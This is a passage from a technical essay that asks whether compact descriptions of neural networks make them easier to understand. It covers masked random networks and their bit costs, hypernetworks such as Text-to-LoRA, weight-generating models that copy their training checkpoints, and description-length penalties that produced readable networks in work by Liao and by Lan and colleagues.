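xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ,

so it depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The two random matrices together play the role of the two random layers in the earlier proofs, and masks over them can imitate the target's product even if neither matrix resembles its counterpart. The value and output matrices form a second pair. The random network therefore needs wider heads but no extra layers.

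For H heads with d inputs and d outputs, Otsuka and colleagues proved that suitable masks exist with probability at least 1 − ε if

n_K ≥ C d log(8Hα³d^(3/2) / ε) and n_V ≥ C d log(2Hαd^(3/2) / ε).

Here n_K is the width of the random query and key matrices, n_V is the width of the random value matrix, and α reflects the size of the inputs. Neither condition includes the length of the text. A small error in every score changes every share by only a small percentage, so the weighted average stays close to the right one however many positions there are.

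Otsuka and colleagues extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, which practically every language model uses to rescale its internal numbers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer. Errors build up across the blocks, and the required width can grow with the square of the number of blocks.

They tested the theorem on a small task, in which a single attention head estimates how fast a point is moving around a circle. They used the subset-sum method to build masks for 100 random heads and measured how far the masked heads' outputs were from the target's. The average error was close to 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), where n is the width, so it halved with about every 12 units of added width. The error did not keep growing as sequences got longer. It was larger in transformers with more blocks, but widening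 them reduced it at the same rate.

They also used edge-popup to train masks for three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Their proof uses larger initial random query and key weights than usual, by a factor of about 2.8 for these models. Scaling the weights this way lowered the loss and brought the masked models closer to trained ones, while factors much above or below 2.8 did worse. This result is useful in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem, because there was no target network and the heads were much narrower than the theorem requires.

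### Clean and tangled targets

Malach and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks can approximate practically any function, so masked random networks can too. Masks can also copy networks with very different internal workings, which matters more for readability.

The target could be the small network from the first section that measures the distance between x and y, a network that computes the same distance with dozens of extra units whose contributions cancel out, or a trained classifier that nobody has managed to explain. Adding units with zero weights to the smaller networks can give all three the same shape. By Pensia and colleagues' theorem, one random network then probably contains close copies of all three, each described by the same seed and a mask with the same number of bits.

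In these constructions, the copies also resemble their targets internally. Orseau and colleagues note that grouping the masked network's units gives back the target's layout, with "virtual" weights in place of the original ones. Someone who found the blocks in the copy of the distance network could add up the products in each block, get numbers close to 1 and −1, and recognise the calculation. The same procedure on the copy of the classifier would recover its trained weights, which would still need explaining. The masked form adds the work of finding the blocks and saves none afterwards. The fact that a network is a masked random network is therefore no evidence that its computation is easy or hard to read.

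### What a copy costs in bits

The mask needs one bit for each candidate, so each target weight requires on the order of log(1/ε) bits. Writing the weight down directly takes about the same number. For example, specifying a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 means naming one of 100 equal intervals, which takes 7 bits. The theorem's logarithm also contains the width and depth of the target, because the errors of many weights add up, but writing the weights down directly would require extra precision for the same reason.

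All the information about the target is in the choice of subsets. The part of the mask that sets up the blocks depends only on the layout and the signs of the random weights, so the receiver can work it out from the seed.

*Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) states the same relationship in terms of network size. A random network with m weights can imitate any target network with up to about m/log₂(1/ε) weights. The largest such target takes about m bits to store at log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, which is also about the size of the mask.

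Pensia and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 397,000 weights. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used an optimisation program to find the best subset. The copy had the same test accuracy as the original, 97.19%. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores because this kind of problem is hard in general. At 21 bits per weight, the mask takes about 1 MB. The original weights take 1.6 MB at 32 bits each, but only about 350 KB when rounded to within 0.01, a third of the mask's size. Some of the mask's extra length made the copied weights more precise than the classifier needed, since most of the errors were well below 0.01.

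A better construction could reduce the constant, but Pensia and colleagues also proved a lower limit. Their proof considers targets that multiply d inputs by a d × d matrix:

1. There are at least (1/2ε)^(d²) such matrices that all differ from one another by more than 2ε.
2. A masked network cannot be within ε of two of them, so each mask copies at most one.
3. A random network with m weights has at most 2ᵐ masks.
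4. If every target is to have at least an even chance of a copy, 2 × 2ᵐ must exceed (1/2ε)^(d²).

Taking logarithms gives

m > d² log₂(1/2ε) − 1.

For ε = 0.01, the random network needs at least 5.6 weights, and therefore 5.6 mask bits, for each of the target's d² weights, whatever distribution the random weights are drawn from. The same counting argument applies to any other code for these matrices, because the code needs enough bits to tell them apart. The mask therefore re-encodes the target without shortening its description.

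Some target networks, such as one that repeats the same few weights many times, have short descriptions. The mask for such a network would look irregular, because each copy of a weight has different random candidates. But a sender could transmit the target's short description and let the receiver compute the mask with an agreed rule, such as "take the first subset that is close enough". The mask therefore has a short description too, which comes from the regularity of the target.

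The known construction for attention needs more mask bits per target weight. A head in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 inputs and a width of 64, so about 98,000 query and key weights determine a query-key product with about 590,000 entries. The mask has to select a subset of the random weights for every entry, which takes about six times as many bits per target weight as copying an ordinary layer to the same accuracy.

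A mask that removes whole units needs only one bit per unit, so it is much shorter, but it is much weaker. Malach and colleagues showed that, in a network with one middle layer, choosing which random units to keep is about as powerful as keeping them all and training only the output weights. Such a network can need exponentially many units, or exponentially large weights, to imitate a single ordinary unit.

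The limit applies to copying arbitrary weights. A mask that only has to perform one task can be shorter, because it does not have to match any particular set of weights. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to compress pictures. Earlier methods trained a small network to reproduce a single picture and sent its weights, at more than 13 bits each. LotteryCodec sends a mask over a larger seeded network, at no more than 1 bit per weight, along with a latent vector and two small trained networks, one of which guides the masked network. Wu and colleagues report that the mask and this guiding network together take fewer bits than the weights they replace. The mask still has to carry information about the picture.

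### Which masks training finds

The proofs start from a target network with known weights and build a mask that makes the random network match it. People who train supermasks have no such target, and Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact". Methods such as edge-popup could find quite different masks, which might be easier to interpret than those in the proofs.

Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find the best mask for every task, because it would also solve the problem of finding the best small network, which is known to be hard. Orseau and colleagues conclude that "Pruning is as hard as learning". Practical methods therefore use searches that are not guaranteed to find the best mask, and their results depend on details that the theorems ignore. When Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on networks with about the same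 number of weights, accuracy varied with the layout of the network. The subset-sum argument also does not apply to the masks that did best on ImageNet. All the random weights in a layer of those networks had the same magnitude, so their sums can only reach evenly spaced values. Separate proofs for two-valued weights get around this by using deeper random networks.

Experiments would thus have to settle whether trained masks tend to be readable. But the argument that a short recipe brings understanding is meant to hold however the recipe was obtained, so a single unreadable masked network refutes it. Pensia and colleagues computed a mask that copied a digit classifier. Anyone can do the same with a network trained in the ordinary way until it is too tangled to explain.

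## Hypernetworks and where their opacity goes

The generators that turn seeds, latent vectors and masks into weights are fixed before training starts. A hypernetwork is a generator that is trained, so it can learn regularities of the task, and a person might find them there. But a hypernetwork is also a neural network, and it may be as hard to understand as the network whose weights it produces.

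### How a hypernetwork produces weights

*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1992, in which a slow network learned to change the weights of a fast one. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, gave such generators their name and used them in modern deep networks. In symbols,

θ = g(z; φ),

where φ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights, θ for the weights of the generated network, and z for a latent vector, which this field usually calls an embedding. Training runs the generated network on examples, measures the loss, and follows the gradient back through θ into φ. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (2023) gives this as the difference from ordinary training, which adjusts θ directly.

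In the simplest design, each layer of the generated network has its own embedding, and all the layers share one generator. Gradient descent learns the embeddings along with φ. Ha and colleagues first tried this on a single layer of an MNIST digit classifier, with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and 12,544 weights. The generator uses 320 parameters to turn an embedding of four numbers into 16 lists of four numbers, one for each input channel. It then turns each list into the 784 weights for that channel, using the same 3,920 parameters every time. The embedding and generator together contain 4,244 numbers, about a third of the layer's original count. Accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training.

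Layers often differ in size, so a generator with a fixed output size has to build large layers from chunks. For an image classifier with 40 layers, Ha and colleagues generated blocks with 16 input and 16 output channels and tiled them. A layer with 32 inputs and 64 outputs needs eight blocks, each with its own embedding of 64 numbers. The number of stored parameters fell from 2.236 million to 0.148 million, or from about 8.9 MB to 0.6 MB at 32 bits each. The error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. By the paper's formulas, the embeddings account for about 62,000 of the 148,000 stored parameters and the generator for about 76,000. Ha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to the shared generator, because different layers need different kinds of filters.

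A hypernetwork can also change the weights in response to the input. Ha and colleagues built a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time, and a smaller recurrent network that rescales the rows of the first network's weight matrices at every step. On a standard text collection, this lowered the average prediction loss from 1.312 to 1.265 bits per character but raised the number of parameters from 4.25 to 4.91 million. This kind of hypernetwork doesn't give a shorter description of the weights, because there is no single set of generated weights to describe. The two networks together amount to one larger network with fixed weights.

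### A generator with three matrices

The linear case is small enough to work through by hand:

W(z) = W₀ + z₁B₁ + z₂B₂.

This is the formula for training in a random subspace, except that training sets the matrices, so they have to be stored.

Suppose the generated network has two positive inputs, x and y. Its two middle units turn negative sums into zero, and its output unit adds their results. The generator produces the four weights into the middle units. W₀ connects x to the first unit and y to the second, both with weight 1. B₁ and B₂ are zero except for a single −1, which is on the connection from y to the first unit in B₁ and from x to the second unit in B₂. The first unit therefore receives x − z₁y, and the second receives y − z₂x.

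| z₁ | z₂ | First unit receives | Second unit receives | Output for 7 and 4 | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x | y | 11 | The sum |
| 1 | 0 | x − y | y | 7 | The larger number |
| 0 | 1 | x | y − x | 7 | The larger number |
| 1 | 1 | x − y | y − x | 3 | The distance |
| ½ | ½ | x − y/2 | y − x/2 | 5.5 | The average, unless one number is more than twice the other |

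Two numbers are enough to select any of these networks, which have four weights each, but the generator's three matrices hold another twelve numbers. Storing m networks this way takes 12 + 2m numbers, compared with 4m for storing them separately, so the generator saves space only when there are at least seven networks. Ha and colleagues considered a linear generator for their recurrent network, but it would have multiplied the memory needed by the length of the embedding, so they rescale rows instead. *Zhyper* (2025), a system for adapting language models, stays close to the linear case. Its hypernetwork turns each description into a handful of numbers per adapted matrix.

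The toy generator is easy to understand completely. The number z₁ controls how strongly y counts against x in the first unit, and z₂ controls how strongly x counts against y in the second. This explains where every weight comes from, but it contains nothing about sums, maximums or distances. To find those, a person has to follow x and y through the generated network, including the step that sets negative values to zero.

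Removing that step shows that the gap is one of principle. The generator still produces the same weights from the same embeddings, so the account of it does not change. But the network with embedding (1, 0) now computes (x − y) + y, which is x, and the one with embedding (1, 1) always outputs zero. An account of the generator describes how z becomes weights, but what the weights compute also depends on the rest of the generated network, which that account leaves out. Someone who also knows the architecture can work out the computation, but only as they could from a plain list of the weights.

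### Adapters for language models

Current hypernetworks mostly produce adapters, which are small additions to the weights of an existing language model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two narrow matrices, called factors, to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two rank-8 factors have 65,536 entries in total, while a full update would have 16.8 million. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives this reduction as the reason for generating the factors, since a hypernetwork that produced full matrices for a large model would have to output billions of numbers.

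*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates adapters from a written description of a task. A separate model turns the text into a vector. The hypernetwork combines this vector with one learned embedding for the layer and another for the type of matrix, and outputs the adapter. An adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the language model in most of the experiments, has 3.4 million numbers. The hypernetwork comes in three sizes. The largest outputs both narrow matrices at once, the medium one outputs one matrix at a time, and the smallest outputs one row or column at a time.

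The hypernetworks were trained on up to 479 tasks, with 128 descriptions of each, and tested on ten benchmarks outside that set. Mistral averaged 55.8% without an adapter and 67.7% with adapters from the largest hypernetwork. However, a single ordinary adapter trained on all the tasks reached 66.3%, so tailoring the adapter to the description contributed only a small part of the gain. On the nine benchmarks where a comparison was possible, adapters trained for each benchmark averaged 73.3%, and the largest hypernetwork's averaged 70.8%.

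The description affects the result. Charakorn and colleagues tested this with hypernetworks trained to reproduce nine existing adapters. New descriptions of the right task gave an average of 72.2%, random strings 63.5%, and descriptions of other tasks 51.4%, worse than using no adapter.

Later systems generate adapters from other kinds of text. *vSFT* (2026) lists versions for documents, code repositories and the skills of AI agents, and adds one that updates an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a different adapter for each prompt, using a set of compact learned codes and one shared hypernetwork. In *SHINE* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues turn a whole passage into an adapter that lets the model answer questions about the passage without rereading it. They argue that generating an adapter in separate chunks ignores dependencies between its parts,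 so their generator passes information between all the layers before it outputs any weights.

*vSFT* lists as an advantage that people can store and edit such adapters in natural language. Because the descriptions are in plain English, these adapters are an unusual test of whether a short description brings understanding. The descriptions cover the task but not how the adapted model carries it out. Charakorn and colleagues describe a word problem about sheep that Mistral got wrong. An adapter generated from "solve this task please" did not help. Two others, one generated from a description that mentioned mathematical reasoning and the other from one that also mentioned programming skill, led to the right answer by different steps. Neither description explains how its adapter changed the model's arithmetic.

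### How many tasks it takes to save space

Suppose the generator has G parameters, each embedding has e numbers, and each task would otherwise need N weights of its own. With b bits per number, m tasks take

b(G + me) bits with a generator, and bmN bits without one.

The generator is shorter when

m > G / (N − e).

For Text-to-LoRA, N is 3.4 million. An embedding of about a thousand numbers is negligible by comparison, so the break-even point is close to G/N.

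| Hypernetwork | Parameters | Average on ten benchmarks | Adapters needed to save space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 55 million | 67.7% | 17 |
| Medium | 34 million | 67.5% | About 10 |
| Small | 5 million | 65.9% | 2 |

Stored separately at 32 bits per number, 479 adapters take about 6.5 GB, while the largest hypernetwork takes 220 MB and the smallest 20 MB. For a single task, however, even the smallest hypernetwork is larger than the adapter it produces, and the largest is 16 times as large. These totals leave out Mistral, which the receiver needs either way, and the model that turns text into vectors, which the receiver doesn't need if the sender supplies the vectors.

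A hypernetwork is an exact description only of the adapters it generates. When Charakorn and colleagues trained hypernetworks to reproduce the nine existing adapters, the two larger hypernetworks matched the adapters' average score of 73.3%. But each was larger than the nine adapters combined, which contain about 31 million numbers. The smallest hypernetwork took less space than the adapters and averaged 73.0%, but its scores on some benchmarks differed widely from the originals'. It scored 75.6% on one benchmark where the original adapter scored 85.0%, and 83.9% on another where the original scored 69.9%. When trained to reproduce hundreds of adapters, the hypernetworks kept only about 65% of the originals' performance.

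The image classifier that Ha and colleagues generated saves space even with only one task, because its layers share a generator as separate tasks otherwise would. The generator produces nearly a thousand blocks of weights, which saves more space than the generator itself takes up.

If the embedding is at least as long as the weights, a hypernetwork doesn't shorten the description, however many tasks share it. This is true of SHINE, which runs a passage through the language model and uses the activations as the embedding. Liu and colleagues designed it to collect at least as many numbers as the adapter contains, to avoid an information bottleneck. The passage may be short, but a receiver needs the language model and the trained additions to turn it into an adapter.

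### Four things to understand

In an ordinary network, the computation from input to output is hard to explain. Generating the network's weights with a hypernetwork does not make that computation easier to explain. It also means explaining the hypernetwork's own weights, the embedding, and how the embedding relates to the generated weights.

Someone who understood the hypernetwork's own weights would know how it builds a network, which networks it can produce and what they have in common. In the image classifier, for example, all the generated filters combine patterns from the same shared matrices, so reading those matrices would show which patterns the layers use. Understanding SHINE's generator would be much harder, because it includes the language model that one is trying to understand.

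Understanding an embedding means knowing how one layer or task differs from the others that share the generator. In the toy example, z₁ = 0 means that the first unit ignores y. In a trained system, the individual numbers may not mean anything, because mixtures of them would work equally well, as with the latent vectors of random subspaces. Text-to-LoRA starts from a readable sentence, but the hypernetwork receives only the vector that another model computes from it.

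A person could study how the embedding affects the weights without examining the hypernetwork's internals, by changing the embedding and recording which weights change. In a linear hypernetwork, a given change to one number in the embedding always has the same effect on the weights. In most others, the effect depends on the rest of the embedding, so results recorded around one task may not hold for another. An accurate account of these effects would show which tasks get similar weights, but similar weights are an imperfect guide to similar behaviour. In the toy example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) give different weights that compute the same function.

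The last thing to understand is the computation the generated network performs when it runs. Only this understanding meets the definition of an interpretable computation, because only it lets us predict how the network will respond to an input and name the steps in between. For the sheep problem, we would have to trace how the adapter changes Mistral's activations as the model works out the total. Understanding the computation doesn't require knowing where the weights came from. The distance network in the table is the same one as in the first section, so the same explanation of its computation applies.

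Hypernetworks that respond to the input are an exception, because their generator runs as part of the computation. When the generator is a small network that rescales the weights of a recurrent network, a person can't predict what the recurrent network will do with the next character without knowing how its weights will be rescaled. Understanding the behaviour therefore requires understanding both the generator and the network it modifies.

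### Generators that copy their training examples

Another family of generators trains on checkpoints, which are saved sets of trained weights, and learns to produce new sets that resemble them. A generator that did this well would presumably have learned something about what good weights have in common. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) separates these generators from hypernetworks, which learn from performance on a task.

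In *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025, published at CVPR 2026), Zeng, Yin and colleagues tested whether four such methods had done so. Hyper-Representations generates classifiers for photographed house numbers, G.pt generates classifiers for handwritten digits, and HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each encode the shape of an aeroplane. P-diff learns from 300 checkpoints of a single training run and generates part of a classifier for photographs. The study did not cover hypernetworks trained on tasks.

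The researchers measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest training checkpoint. For HyperDiffusion, 94.4% of the generated networks were within 10 of a checkpoint, although the training checkpoints were all at least 50 apart. The generated networks also behaved like the checkpoints they resembled. Those from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their nearest checkpoint on 98.5% of test pictures, while a training checkpoint and its nearest neighbour agreed on 75.6%.

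Zeng and colleagues then compared the methods with adding random noise to the checkpoints. At the same degree of novelty, the noisy copies generally performed as well as the generated networks. Only p-diff did better than noise, but averaging 16 of its training checkpoints gave about the same accuracy and novelty.

Two further experiments suggest that HyperDiffusion had not learned what makes the weights work. The researchers trained it on networks whose weights were all random, and it copied those just as closely. They also trained it on networks with some of their middle units in a different order, which does not affect what a network computes. After a single reordering, HyperDiffusion no longer produced recognisable shapes.

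None of the four generators is a short description. According to the supplement to *Generative Modeling of Weights*, HyperDiffusion has 1.4 billion parameters, while its 2,749 training checkpoints contain 101 million numbers in total. It would save space only if it produced more than about 38,000 different networks. The other three generators are between about 5 and 31 times as large as their training sets, so all four had ample room to store their training examples.

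More training data can prevent the copying, but doesn't always. When the researchers trained G.pt on 20.4 million checkpoints instead of 2.1 million, the networks it generated were no longer unusually close to the training examples. Hyper-Representations kept copying even after an increase from 2,896 to 24,136 checkpoints. The study left out hypernetworks trained on tasks, so it is not evidence that Text-to-LoRA copies. But it does show that a generator can produce networks that work well without having captured any regularity that a reader could learn from.

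Charakorn and colleagues found a related weakness in hypernetworks trained to reproduce existing adapters. On unseen tasks, these hypernetworks averaged 61.8%, compared with 66.3% for hypernetworks trained directly on task performance. Their explanation is that adapters for similar tasks do not lie close together in weight space, so a hypernetwork trained to match adapter weights benefits little from similarities between tasks.

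### Regularities that a generator may reveal

This last finding also supports a defense of hypernetworks. If similar tasks can have very different weights, a person comparing the weights may miss what the tasks share, but a generator trained on all of them might reveal it. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (ICML 2026) argues that good networks occupy low-dimensional, highly structured regions of weight space. If so, a good generator's embedding could serve as coordinates for such a region.

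Measurements by Zeng and colleagues are consistent with the claim about dimensions. The house-number classifiers have about 2,450 weights each, but they estimate that 43 to 84 variables are enough to summarise how the classifiers differ. The same method gives only 8 to 17 for the house-number pictures. However, the trained vectors in random subspaces show that a region can have few dimensions without those dimensions being readable.

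Charakorn and colleagues plotted Text-to-LoRA's activations for the ten benchmarks in two dimensions. Activations for the same benchmark clustered together, and the two coding benchmarks were close to each other. The researchers conclude that the hypernetwork gives similar adapters to tasks with similar meanings. But the descriptions of the two coding benchmarks probably resemble each other, so some of the clustering may come from the model that encodes the descriptions. The plot also doesn't show what the coding adapters do to Mistral.

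In a clearer case, Ha and colleagues gave a hypernetwork the coordinates of each weight in a fully connected network, and it approximately recovered the repeated filters of a convolutional architecture. Nobody had built this repetition into the generated network. A person who noticed it would have learned something about the computation, namely that the network detects the same local patterns throughout its input. The hypernetwork helped because it computed each weight from that weight's position, which made a rule about positions easy to express. The person would still have to find out which patterns the filters detect.

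The recurrent network from the same paper is a more modest example. When it generated text in the style of Wikipedia, its weights hardly changed in the middle of words such as "reservation" and changed most between words. This suggests that the hypernetwork adjusts the main network where the next character is hardest to predict. Ha and colleagues also asked whether the hypernetwork had learned something similar to layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations that performed about equally well. The distribution of activations was very different, which suggests that the two methods work differently.

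Researchers have also used hypernetworks to interpret other networks, and at least one group has designed a hypernetwork to produce readable networks. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to locate concepts in the activations of the language model Llama 3 8B. The hypernetwork receives a phrase such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations for two texts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It then selects the relevant tokens and a 128-dimensional part of their 4,096-dimensional activations. A program copies that part from "Paris" to "Vienna". If the model then continues "Vienna is in" with "France", this is evidence that the selected part encodes the country. The method achieved the best results up to then on a benchmark that also checks whether other facts about the city stay the same.

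Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful enough hypernetwork might add new information to the model instead of finding what is already there, and they restricted its design and training to reduce this risk. Patterns found in a generator call for the same caution, because they are only hypotheses about the generated network. Testing one requires changing the relevant part of that network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

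## Cases in which pressure for shortness produced readable networks

In a few experiments, researchers penalised long descriptions during training and obtained networks that people could read. These experiments are the best evidence that networks with shorter descriptions tend to be easier to understand.

Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, argue that simpler weights should be easier to interpret. A hypernetwork that can store only a little information about a network has to build the weights from repeated patterns, such as many copies of one small circuit. People can analyze such patterns more easily than unrelated numbers. They add that generative models already produce text and pictures that people can interpret, so a model that generates weights might produce interpretable weights. That analogy is weak because those models learn from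 text and pictures that people made, while this hypernetwork has no readable networks to learn from.

### A penalty on stored information

The generated network has to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers, a quantity called the L1 norm. For example, the L1 norm of 3 and −2 is 5. The network has 16 inputs, 48 middle units and one output unit, and a total of 865 weights and biases (constants that units add to their sums).

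The hypernetwork works in four stages. At each stage it receives information about where every weight sits in the network, along with five fresh random numbers per weight. It can also learn specific values for individual weights, but these have to pass through a noisy channel between two halves of the hypernetwork, an encoder and a decoder, and only the decoder outputs weights. A quantity D measures how much information gets through. It is zero when the decoder could have predicted everything that the encoder sent. Training minimises

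log(L + βD),

where L is the generated network's loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the hypernetwork can memorise weights almost freely. When β is large, it has to make do with patterns and random numbers, neither of which adds to D. The hypernetwork's own weights don't add to D either, so D is only part of a full description length.

Liao and colleagues repeated the training with 33 random seeds. Each run covered the whole range of penalties, because another network took β as input and produced the hypernetwork's weights. They generated networks for values of β between 10⁻¹² and 1 and looked for the algorithms inside them.

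### Three ways to add up absolute values

They found three algorithms, although they had expected only the first. The formulas use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, but the actual networks used swish, a smoother function with a similar shape.

The double-sided algorithm gives each input one unit for positive values and another for negative values:

‖x‖₁ = Σ ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ ReLU(−xᵢ).

For 3 and −2, the first sum is 3 + 0 and the second is 0 + 2, so the output is 5. The small network that measures the distance between two numbers applies the same method to their difference. With 16 inputs, the algorithm needs 32 middle units.

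The pudding algorithm adds the inputs with their signs and then corrects for the negative ones:

‖x‖₁ = 2 Σ ReLU(−xᵢ) + Σ xᵢ.

The plain sum of 3 and −2 is 1. The 2 is subtracted when it should be added, so adding twice 2 gives the right answer, 5. A mirror-image version doubles the positive inputs and subtracts the plain sum. One unit with a large bias can pass on the plain sum, so 17 middle units are enough for 16 inputs. Liao and colleagues had not realised that 17 were enough. This algorithm was the most common, though the generated networks nearly always implemented it imperfectly.

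The convexity algorithm has no special units for particular inputs:

‖x‖₁ ≈ α Σ swish(Σ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ), with each Wᵢⱼ drawn at random from a distribution D′.

The outer sum runs over the 48 middle units, α is a constant, and D′ is usually symmetric around zero. Each unit produces a ramp that rises in a random direction. Together the ramps form a bowl, and the L1 norm is also bowl-shaped, or convex.

However, the bowl is the wrong shape. If the network has many units, normally distributed weights and ReLU in place of swish, the sum depends only on the ordinary length of the input, √(x₁² + x₂² + …). The inputs (3, −2) and (5, 0) both have an L1 norm of 5, but their lengths are 3.6 and 5, so the network would give different answers. The network still does fairly well on random inputs, because the length of 16 normally distributed numbers accounts for about 89% of the variation in their L1 norm.

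### When random weights are the cheapest solution

The convexity algorithm always appeared first in training. Some hypernetworks later switched to the pudding or double-sided algorithm, and some went from pudding to double-sided. Often only the networks with a small β switched, while those with a large β kept their random weights. Liao and colleagues describe the convexity algorithm as the simplest and easiest to learn of the three, and the double-sided algorithm as the hardest to learn but the most accurate.

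The strongest pressure for shortness often produced random weights instead of a neat circuit. The penalty can favor random weights because assigning particular units to particular inputs may require stored information, while drawing every weight from the same distribution requires almost none. Counting the random numbers would hardly change the comparison, because a short seed can generate all 768 weights between the inputs and the middle units.

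The pudding algorithm shows that structure can be described just as briefly. In most runs that found it, D rose considerably as β fell, but in one group of runs D stayed near zero for every β. Liao and colleagues suspected that the hypernetworks in this group assigned middle units to inputs at random each time they generated a network, while the others had memorised an assignment. A fixed assignment would have to be memorised because the hypernetwork receives labels for the inputs but not for the middle units, so it cannot follow a rule such as "unit 1 serves input 1". There are about 2⁸⁵ ways to give each of 16 inputs its own unit out of 48.

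To test this, they generated networks without the encoder. The decoder then has to draw the latent values from its own predictions, so anything memorised in the encoder is lost, but the supply of random numbers is unaffected. Only the hypernetworks with D near zero still produced working pudding networks.

The two algorithms use randomness differently. In a pudding network with a random assignment, the randomness mainly determines which middle unit handles which input. A reader can ignore this because reordering the middle units does not change what the network computes. In a convexity network, the random numbers are the weights that carry out the computation. Both kinds of network can have a D of nearly zero, so the penalty favors neither. Those runs produced pudding networks because they had a lower loss.

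Hypernetworks that assigned units at random could generate networks of other sizes without retraining, including networks with more than 16 inputs. Many of these had about the same loss as networks of the original size, and the loss stayed low when the numbers of inputs and middle units grew together. Liao and colleagues conclude that the hypernetwork had learned a general method for building networks that compute L1 norms, which is more than a compact record of 865 numbers would provide.

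### The comparison with ordinary training

As a baseline, Liao and colleagues trained the same network directly with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. It had a lower loss than the generated networks but was much harder to interpret, and they offer only a hypothesis about how it works. Some middle units each seem to handle a single input, sometimes with several units for the same input, and produce the bend at zero in its absolute value. The remaining units connect to every input with irregular strengths and correct the slopes. If this is right, the network uses a messier version of the pudding algorithm.

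The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The hypernetwork was designed to reuse the same operations for every weight, so it would probably favour regular patterns even with β set to zero. A comparison with ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights or on the number of connections would have helped separate the effect of the penalty from that of the hypernetwork's design, but the paper does not include one.

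The researchers also judged by eye what was readable. They drew each network as a diagram in which strongly connected units attract each other and all units repel each other, and recognised the algorithms by their symmetries. To sort the remaining networks automatically, they defined numerical measures, such as the size of the largest weight, and picked the boundaries between the algorithms by hand. Anyone can check the formulas' predictions, but nobody tested whether other people could work out the algorithms from the weights.

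Liao and colleagues mostly treated the hypernetwork as a black box, and understood the generated networks only by studying them directly. Their result therefore supports the claim that penalizing description length can lead training to more readable networks, but not that having the short description is enough to understand them.

In his thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), Liao reports that penalties on complexity led to sparse connections, shared weights and duplicated circuits. All three make a network easier to read, but the task was to compute the L1 norm, which has a simple solution of this kind that is easy to recognise. Face recognition may have no equally simple solution.

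### Networks selected by their full code length

There is stronger evidence from a method that counts the whole network. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for networks with the lowest two-part description length,

|G| + |D:G|,

where |G| counts the bits for the network and |D:G| the bits for the training data given the network. Every unit and connection adds to |G|. Weights are fractions, and those with small numerators and denominators are the cheapest. Activation functions have prices too, from nothing for a unit that just passes on its sum to 8 bits for one that jumps from 0 to 1.

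Gradient descent cannot optimize this score, because adding a unit or changing a fraction makes the score jump. Lan and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, with 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations. Mutations could add or remove units and connections, or change weights.

One task was to predict the next character in strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The winning network has a single hidden unit, which feeds its value back to itself and works as a counter. Each a adds 2 to the counter, and a bias subtracts 1 at every step. For the string aabb, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and when it reaches 0 the network predicts the end of the string.

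The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could trace every unit's value for a string of any length. They proved that its predicted probabilities are correct to within one in a million for all such strings, although the training strings had at most 22 a's. For comparison, they trained ordinary recurrent networks in 84 configurations. None of these got every predictable character right on longer strings, although the best reached 99.8%.

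Another network had to learn strings in which the number of c's equals the number of a's and b's together. It has only one counter, which counts every character that is not a c. A third network adds binary numbers of any length exactly, using one unit to hold the carried digit. In these cases the short description also explained how the network worked, because a person could follow each number in it through the calculation.

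The choice of code helps explain why pressure for shortness led to structure here but often to randomness in the hypernetworks. Lan and colleagues' code has no instruction for drawing random numbers, so a network can only become shorter by having fewer or simpler parts. Gauderis and colleagues' guarantee requires a code of this kind, which favours models that are easier to interpret. The data term also matters, because minimising |G| alone would favour tiny networks that predict badly.

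These networks are very small, with 7 to 10 units for most tasks, and the search did poorly on a slightly harder task, matching two kinds of brackets, which requires a memory for the order in which they opened. Lan and colleagues built a 23-unit network by hand that does this, with a total score of 147,804 bits, but the search stopped at a network with a higher, and therefore worse, score of 148,497 bits.

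Gradient descent scales much better, but the penalties people usually combine with it don't measure description length. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length* (2024) points out that penalising large weights is a poor substitute for penalising long codes, because a small weight can contain a lot of information. For example, a weight of 0.01373 is much smaller than a weight of 2 but takes more digits to write.

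### Code lengths made of seeds

Liao later found a way to estimate code lengths that works with gradient descent. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system for solving visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC trains a new network with 76,000 weights on each puzzle, using no other data, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. It solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles.

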